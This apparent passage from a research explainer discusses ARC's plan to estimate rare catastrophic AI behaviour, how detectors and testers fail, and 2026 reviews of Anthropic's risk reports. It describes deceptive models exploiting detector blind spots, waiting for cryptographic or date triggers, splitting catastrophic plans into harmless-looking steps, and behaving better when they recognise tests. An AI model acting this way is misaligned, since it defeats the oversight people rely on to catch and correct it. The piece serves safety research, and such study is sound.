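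ARC doesn't know how to build a suitable detector. Its default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI examine the stronger model's suggestions. The weaker AI would get more time to think. It could question the stronger model about each part of a plan, run experiments to check the answers, and flag anything it didn't understand.

Let s be the rate at which a model attempts something catastrophic, d the chance that the detector recognizes the attempt, and f the rate of false alarms. The detector then returns 1 with a probability of about

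s · d + f.

The table applies this to the two invented assistants.

| Detector | Flag rate, benign assistant | Flag rate, deceptive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes every catastrophe, no false alarms | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁻¹² |
| Recognizes one catastrophe in a million, no false alarms | 10⁻⁴⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Never recognizes the catastrophes that the deceptive assistant chooses | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| Recognizes every catastrophe, one false alarm in a billion | 1.000 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁹ |

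A detector that misses nearly everything can still distinguish the two assistants. ARC makes the same point with an imaginary vault guarded by an AI. A thief who is good at fooling the sensors might still get caught once in a trillion attempts, so developers could estimate the probability of detectable tampering and train the AI to lower it. On the forum, the person who made this proposal thought a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe would be enough. If every catastrophe has at least that chance of being flagged, the catastrophe rate is at most a million times the flag rate, so training the flag rate down to 10⁻³⁰ would keep the catastrophe rate at or below 10⁻²⁴.

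This bound disappears if there is even one kind of catastrophe that the detector can never recognize. A deceptive model that had learned of this blind spot could produce only that kind of catastrophe and look benign. Training against the detector might push a model toward the blind spot, because only the catastrophes that the detector recognizes raise the estimate.

False alarms are as much of a problem as blind spots. With a false alarm rate of one in a billion, an estimator would have to be accurate to within about 0.1% to tell the assistants apart, rather than roughly right. ARC compares the problem to image classifiers, which can give almost any answer after small, carefully chosen changes to an image. Some harmless suggestions might mislead a catastrophe detector in the same way, and a wide input distribution may well contain prompts that elicit them. Telling the weaker AI to flag whatever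 it doesn't understand would reduce the blind spots but add false alarms.

ARC hopes to improve an imperfect detector by examining why an action looked benign. The action may really be benign, or the model may have selected it to look benign, and ARC thinks these two reasons should leave different traces inside the model. Mechanistic anomaly detection is based on this idea, and its results in experiments so far have been inconsistent. ARC has not made the detector a priority because it thinks it is more likely to fail at estimating the probability of catastrophe than at finding a definition of catastrophe that would make the estimate useful.

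### Waiting for an input the testers can't write

ARC's argument also requires the deceptive model to misbehave often enough on the testers' distribution to be distinguishable from a benign model. Suppose the model misbehaves only when its input appears to come from 2032, as in Hilton's example, and it checks 20 details to determine the year. If the testers randomize all 20, with an independent one-in-ten chance of getting each one right, an input passes every check with probability 10⁻²⁰, which is still far above a benign model's rate of 10⁻⁴⁰. If the model checks 40 such details, the probability falls to 10⁻⁴⁰ and the estimate no longer distinguishes it from the benign model.

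Testers also have to think of the right details to randomize. An audience member at Hilton's talk doubted they could, and pointed out that nobody would have predicted that people would like ice cream, or that it would have to be frozen.

The trigger could be much harder to produce than a convincing newspaper. ARC suggests that a model might pick a cryptographic puzzle that it expects somebody to solve, and misbehave when it sees the solution. If the solution is a 128-bit number, a random guess has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ of being right, which is only 30 times the benign rate. For a 256-bit number the probability is about 10⁻⁷⁷, so the deceptive model would fail far less often than a benign one.

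Hilton proposes handling the cryptographic case by describing the inputs without finding any of them. For example, testers could specify "all inputs that hash to a long string of zeros" and have the estimator work from that description. If the model misbehaves on every such input, its probability of catastrophe on this distribution is 1. But the testers would have to guess what kind of puzzle triggers the misbehavior.

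More generally, ARC hopes to know as much about the input distribution as the model has learned. If the model has learned that it will encounter a certain opportunity, the estimate should reflect that. For instance, if the model assigns a 10% chance to somebody publishing the solution next year, the estimated risk for that year should be about 10%, not 10⁻⁷⁷. ARC hopes to get this knowledge the way it plans to get other advice, by following training and using all the information that training used. The finished weights may not be enough, because an undetectable backdoor can hide a trigger in them.

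This would solve the problem of the unknown trigger if the estimator could extract the model's beliefs. ARC has worked on extracting beliefs under the name "eliciting latent knowledge", and concluded that the training methods it had proposed wouldn't always work. A model might also adopt a trigger without any belief about when it will appear. The estimator could still discover the trigger, but would have no forecast to use in place of the testers' distribution.

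### Thousands of steps instead of one

In ARC's simplest picture, a model reads an input and produces an action in a single pass. AI agents instead write thousands of tokens of reasoning, run programs and read the results. For an agent that makes T passes, the chance that at least one produces a catastrophic output is at most

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T,

where p_t is the tail probability on the inputs that reach pass t. If each were 10⁻¹², 10,000 passes would have a total risk of at most 10⁻⁸. But every pass after the first takes in what the model has already written, so an estimate of p₁ doesn't determine the others. An agent could also carry out a catastrophic plan in steps that each look harmless to the detector.

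A commenter in the forum discussion doubted that methods for a single pass would extend to long reasoning. Choosing a token is a discrete step, while the calculations inside a network are smooth. Long answers also involve many more layers. A 64-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens goes through 640,000 layer calculations, and sampling already outperformed cumulant propagation on random networks with 32 layers. The commenter also thought that useful reasoning has to consider warning signs before dismissing them. An estimator would then have to establish that the reasoning always reaches a safe conclusion, not just that the activations avoid some dangerous region.

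The same difficulty applies to the detector, because ARC's plan for it involves long reasoning and experiments. The commenter argued that a detector that needed only one pass of a weak model would use little enough compute to run on every output, and would solve most of the same problems without a tail estimate. The proposal's author replied that monitoring doesn't produce a model that developers can expect to be safe, and that blocking an action may not always be safe.

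The author agreed that there is a gap for long reasoning but thought it was probably not that bad. Estimating the risk from even a single pass should already require a method that can handle the abstract concepts the model uses, and long reasoning would need something similar. The author also argued that a model's reasoning stays coherent as it gets longer, so something must keep it stable, and an estimator could try to represent whatever does so instead of every activation. For an agent that runs Python programs, the estimator might replace each program's result with the model's expectations of it. These replies describe what a successful method would do, but nobody has built one. Hilton agreed that a method able to handle sampling and calls to Python sounds "scarily ambitious".

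### What evaluators relied on in 2026

Without such estimates, AI companies and outside evaluators have to combine several kinds of indirect evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls unknown, severe misalignment that is pervasive "very unlikely". For misalignment that depends on context, it claims only that the expected harm is low. Among its limitations, it lists that some forms of context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects, and that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

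METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged the risk of sabotage to be low, partly because Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 had limited capabilities. In a March review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it.

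Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

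The invented assistant shows why good behavior in tests is weak evidence about deliberate but rare failures. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 1% estimate that a model is deceptive, and a deceptive model would misbehave on one test in a trillion. A million tests without misbehavior should lower that estimate by only about a millionth of its value, and more tests of the same kind would hardly help. Test results can also mislead. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks.

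Evidence of limited capabilities avoids this problem, because a model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect whatever its aims are. But evaluators have to know what the model can do, and Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Evaluators also need new evidence for each more capable model, and Anthropic acknowledges that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.
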